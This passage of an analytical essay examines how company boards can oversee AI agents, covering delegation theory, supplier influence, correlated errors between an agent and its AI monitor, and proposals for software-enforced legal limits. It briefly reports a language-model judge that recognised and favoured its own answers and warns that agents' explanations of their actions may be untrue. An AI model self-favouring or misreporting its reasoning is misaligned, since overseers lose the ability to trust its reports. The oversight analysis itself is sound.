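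The figures from those studies don't belong in the formula above, because the studies compare two models on the same question, while r compares different decisions. The studies are more relevant when a company uses one model to check another, because even a checker from a different supplier may make the same mistakes as the agent. Upgrading both models might make their remaining mistakes more alike.

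### Who really decides

In Aghion and Tirole's account, overloaded directors keep the right to decide, but control passes to the managers who prepare proposals. With an AI agent, control can pass further, to the supplier that trained the model, the engineer who wrote its instructions, or another AI that selects which results the directors see.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that the standard theories of delegation assume an organisation sets its own limits on decisions and can revise them. This assumption is only partly true for a company that rents a model, because the company can rewrite the agent's instructions but usually can't change the training that determines how the agent interprets them.

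Whoever designs a report can also steer its readers without lying. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a result by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow that shows how. Suppose 30% of a supplier's updates improve the agent and the rest make it worse. The directors accept an update if they think it at least 50% likely to be an improvement, so with full information they would accept 30% of updates. Now suppose the supplier designs a test that passes every good update and three in seven of the bad ones. The good updates that pass make up 30% of all updates, and the bad ones that pass make up another 30%. An update that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being an improvement, so the directors accept 60% of updates, half of them harmful. The directors may know exactly how the test works, but they have no better one.

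Using an AI to filter reports raises further problems. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which a language model acting as a judge recognised its own answers and scored them higher than other models' answers. A human agent is legally expected to pass on facts that matter to the principal, but Kolt notes that scientists can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

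Aghion and Tirole's directors lose control to someone better informed, but control may also end up with nobody. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers don't know the weaknesses.

The company can still switch the agent off, keep its own records and change supplier. It can also bargain for information. The FCA requires a financial firm that outsources important work to make sure the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect that work, and gives access to the firm, its auditors and the regulator. Reed and colleagues say such duties led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. An ordinary retailer has no regulator strengthening its bargaining position, so it may have to pay for similar terms or choose a supplier that already offers them.

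The retailer can find out how much control it has kept by moving 1% of its requests to another supplier's model. The board's authority is real if this takes a week, but not if it takes a year, because the supplier could then impose an unwelcome change and the board would have to accept it. An auditor could also compare a random sample of decisions with the reports the directors received for the same period. Large differences would mean that whoever filters the reports is deciding what the board worries about.

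### What banks, exchanges and insurers already do

The strongest reply to all these worries is that financial companies have overseen automated decisions in bulk for decades. A bank's directors don't ratify each loan. Strine recommends that they see how the loan-screening system works from the viewpoint of a loan officer and of a customer, and learn what checks the bank has on it. Exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Knight Capital's collapse shows that such companies can fail badly, but its software lacked an automatic limit that the company already knew how to build.

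Insurers have long dealt with correlated losses. One storm can damage 10,000 houses, so an insurer limits how many it covers on one stretch of coast and pays other insurers to share the risk. The retailer could likewise limit how much money may depend on a shared model in a day, across all the retailer's agents. It can do this without knowing r precisely, as long as it accepts that r isn't zero.

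Monitoring may also become cheaper. A manager's reasons for a deal may survive only in her memory, whereas the payment system can record every refund. The company in the earlier example lost 100/(1 + m) when it spent m on monitoring, both in thousands of pounds, and it did best by spending £9,000 and losing £10,000. If better records made each pound of monitoring four times as effective, the loss would be 100/(1 + 4m). The company would then do best by spending £4,750 and losing £5,000, so it should tolerate less loss even though it would spend less on monitoring.

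*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another way to reduce monitoring costs, by giving the agent wider rights and reviewing fewer of its acts. Residual loss then rises. When monitoring costs fall, directors should therefore ask whether reviews have become more efficient or people have stopped doing them.

Legal expectations may also rise. Blycha and colleagues argue that once a tool can perform a duty quickly and at reasonable cost, courts and regulators tend to treat using it as part of the duty. But a company's findings can also be used against it. Reed and colleagues point out that a single finding of bias at a bank could count as a breach of several sets of rules.

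The financial precedents fit some agents better than others. A credit model takes the same few inputs each time, but a refund agent must handle whatever a customer writes. The refund agent's records also show what it did more reliably than why, because a model's explanation need not be true, as Reed and colleagues warn. If companies with years of complete records took as long as everyone else to find planted faults, the case for low-cost monitoring would be much weaker.

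### Whether boards should adapt or step back

Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks boards can adapt. He would have directors start by asking how the company uses AI to make money. He would then assign the main legal and ethical risks of that business to a committee with relevant industry experience, because audit committees already have too much to do and their members are chosen for financial knowledge. He thinks directors should use AI to test their own thinking, and that those who can't or won't learn about it may need to leave. He believes governance rules have favoured independence too much over expertise, which fits the evidence that outside directors help little when information is hard to get.

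His best illustration comes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had supposedly protected itself against a fall in its share price through separate entities, but it had funded them with its own shares. The protection would so fail exactly when Enron needed it, and a director who asked for a plain explanation would have seen this. An AI monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches could similarly fail when it is needed.

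Strine first gave the paper as a speech in April 2024 and didn't try to cover developments after that summer. His examples, such as loan screening and pricing, involve high volumes of decisions but barely cover agents that plan their own steps. Rather than rely on boards alone, he leans, at least at first, towards making companies pay for harm their AI causes, whether or not they were careless. It would count against his approach if boards that had adopted his suggestions took as long to find and stop faulty agents as similar boards that hadn't.

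In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects directors' oversight of many tasks to become redundant. He imagines a company whose tax software reads new tax law and updates its own advice. As long as human specialists are better at this, directors may need them to check the software. Once the software is better, directors need only make sure that it stays better, perhaps by confirming that it is up to date. Fagan extends the argument to monitoring itself, and says boards will remain essential only where people are at least competitive with machines.

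In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked dangerous commands far more often than human testers did, which gives Fagan some support. But a calculator's answers are easy to verify, and people agree on what a right answer is. The retailer's directors have to decide how many wrong refusals they would accept to prevent a wrong approval, and greater accuracy doesn't settle that. Someone also has to check, without relying on the machine, whether it still does better than people. Fagan's prediction would look wrong if companies that dropped human review suffered more serious failures, even though machine monitors had beaten people on average for years. It would look right if human review added nothing, even for faults that the agent and its monitor shared.

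Reed and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. They say oversight is meaningful only if reviewers can see what a system is doing, understand it, and have the authority and practical means to act. Agents are hard to observe and can't reliably explain themselves, so governance may become a "performative exercise" in which a company keeps holding meetings and filing reports without gaining any control.

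This argument overstates the need for understanding. A supervisor can't see inside a clerk's head either, but she can still count errors and change the procedure that causes them. The argument is much stronger for rare disasters. If each of the refund agent's decisions had a one-in-50-million chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin in a year would be about 25%. Most years would pass without incident, and no sample of past decisions from those years would reveal the danger.

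They say that an individual breach is little help in predicting whether the agent will act the same way again. The retailer could easily test this by writing new requests that resemble last quarter's wrong refusals and seeing how the agent decides. If it fails on these far more often than on other requests, people can learn from its mistakes without understanding its workings, and governance is more than a performance. If repairs work only for the exact cases that prompted them, their pessimism is justified.

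Reed and colleagues want reviewers to have live access to logs and the authority to suspend a system, probably with help from supervisory AI. They also propose that an agent's decisions should be at least as good as a person's in the same situation. That is a sensible minimum, but a board shouldn't apply it only to averages, because an agent could match the clerks' yearly error rate and still make most of its mistakes in one week.

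Blycha and colleagues (November 2026) would have software enforce legal limits each time an agent acts. The company would register each agent to an identified legal person and write the agent's authority in a form the software can apply. Before each act, the software would allow it, refuse it, forward it or send it to a responsible person. For the refund agent, it might allow a £60 refund, refuse a £300 one, and send an employee any message that could mislead a customer about legal rights. If too many cases reached that employee, it would narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. A component that learned from the employee's decisions could restrict the agent further but never give it new powers.

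This design handles the problem of speed better than the other three proposals, because nobody has to react in time. It relies on layers of checks. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful acts would together miss only one in 1,000. But if all three missed the same 2% of harmful acts, at least 20 in 1,000 would get through. Blycha and colleagues recognise this and would spread the checks across different models and organisations, though the research on correlated errors suggests that different models may still make too many of the same mistakes.

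The system also depends on directors and lawyers foreseeing the right cases. Blycha and colleagues concede that bad drafting could do more harm than it prevents, that a person may approve an act without considering it, and that agents outside the system can still act wherever nobody checks for registration. They expect drafting these instruments to become a new market for lawyers. They are running simulations to compare the harm agents do under this system and under existing controls, but have not yet reported the results. If total harm fell only slightly, or moved to acts the drafters hadn't mentioned, faster enforcement would not have solved the problem of writing good rules.
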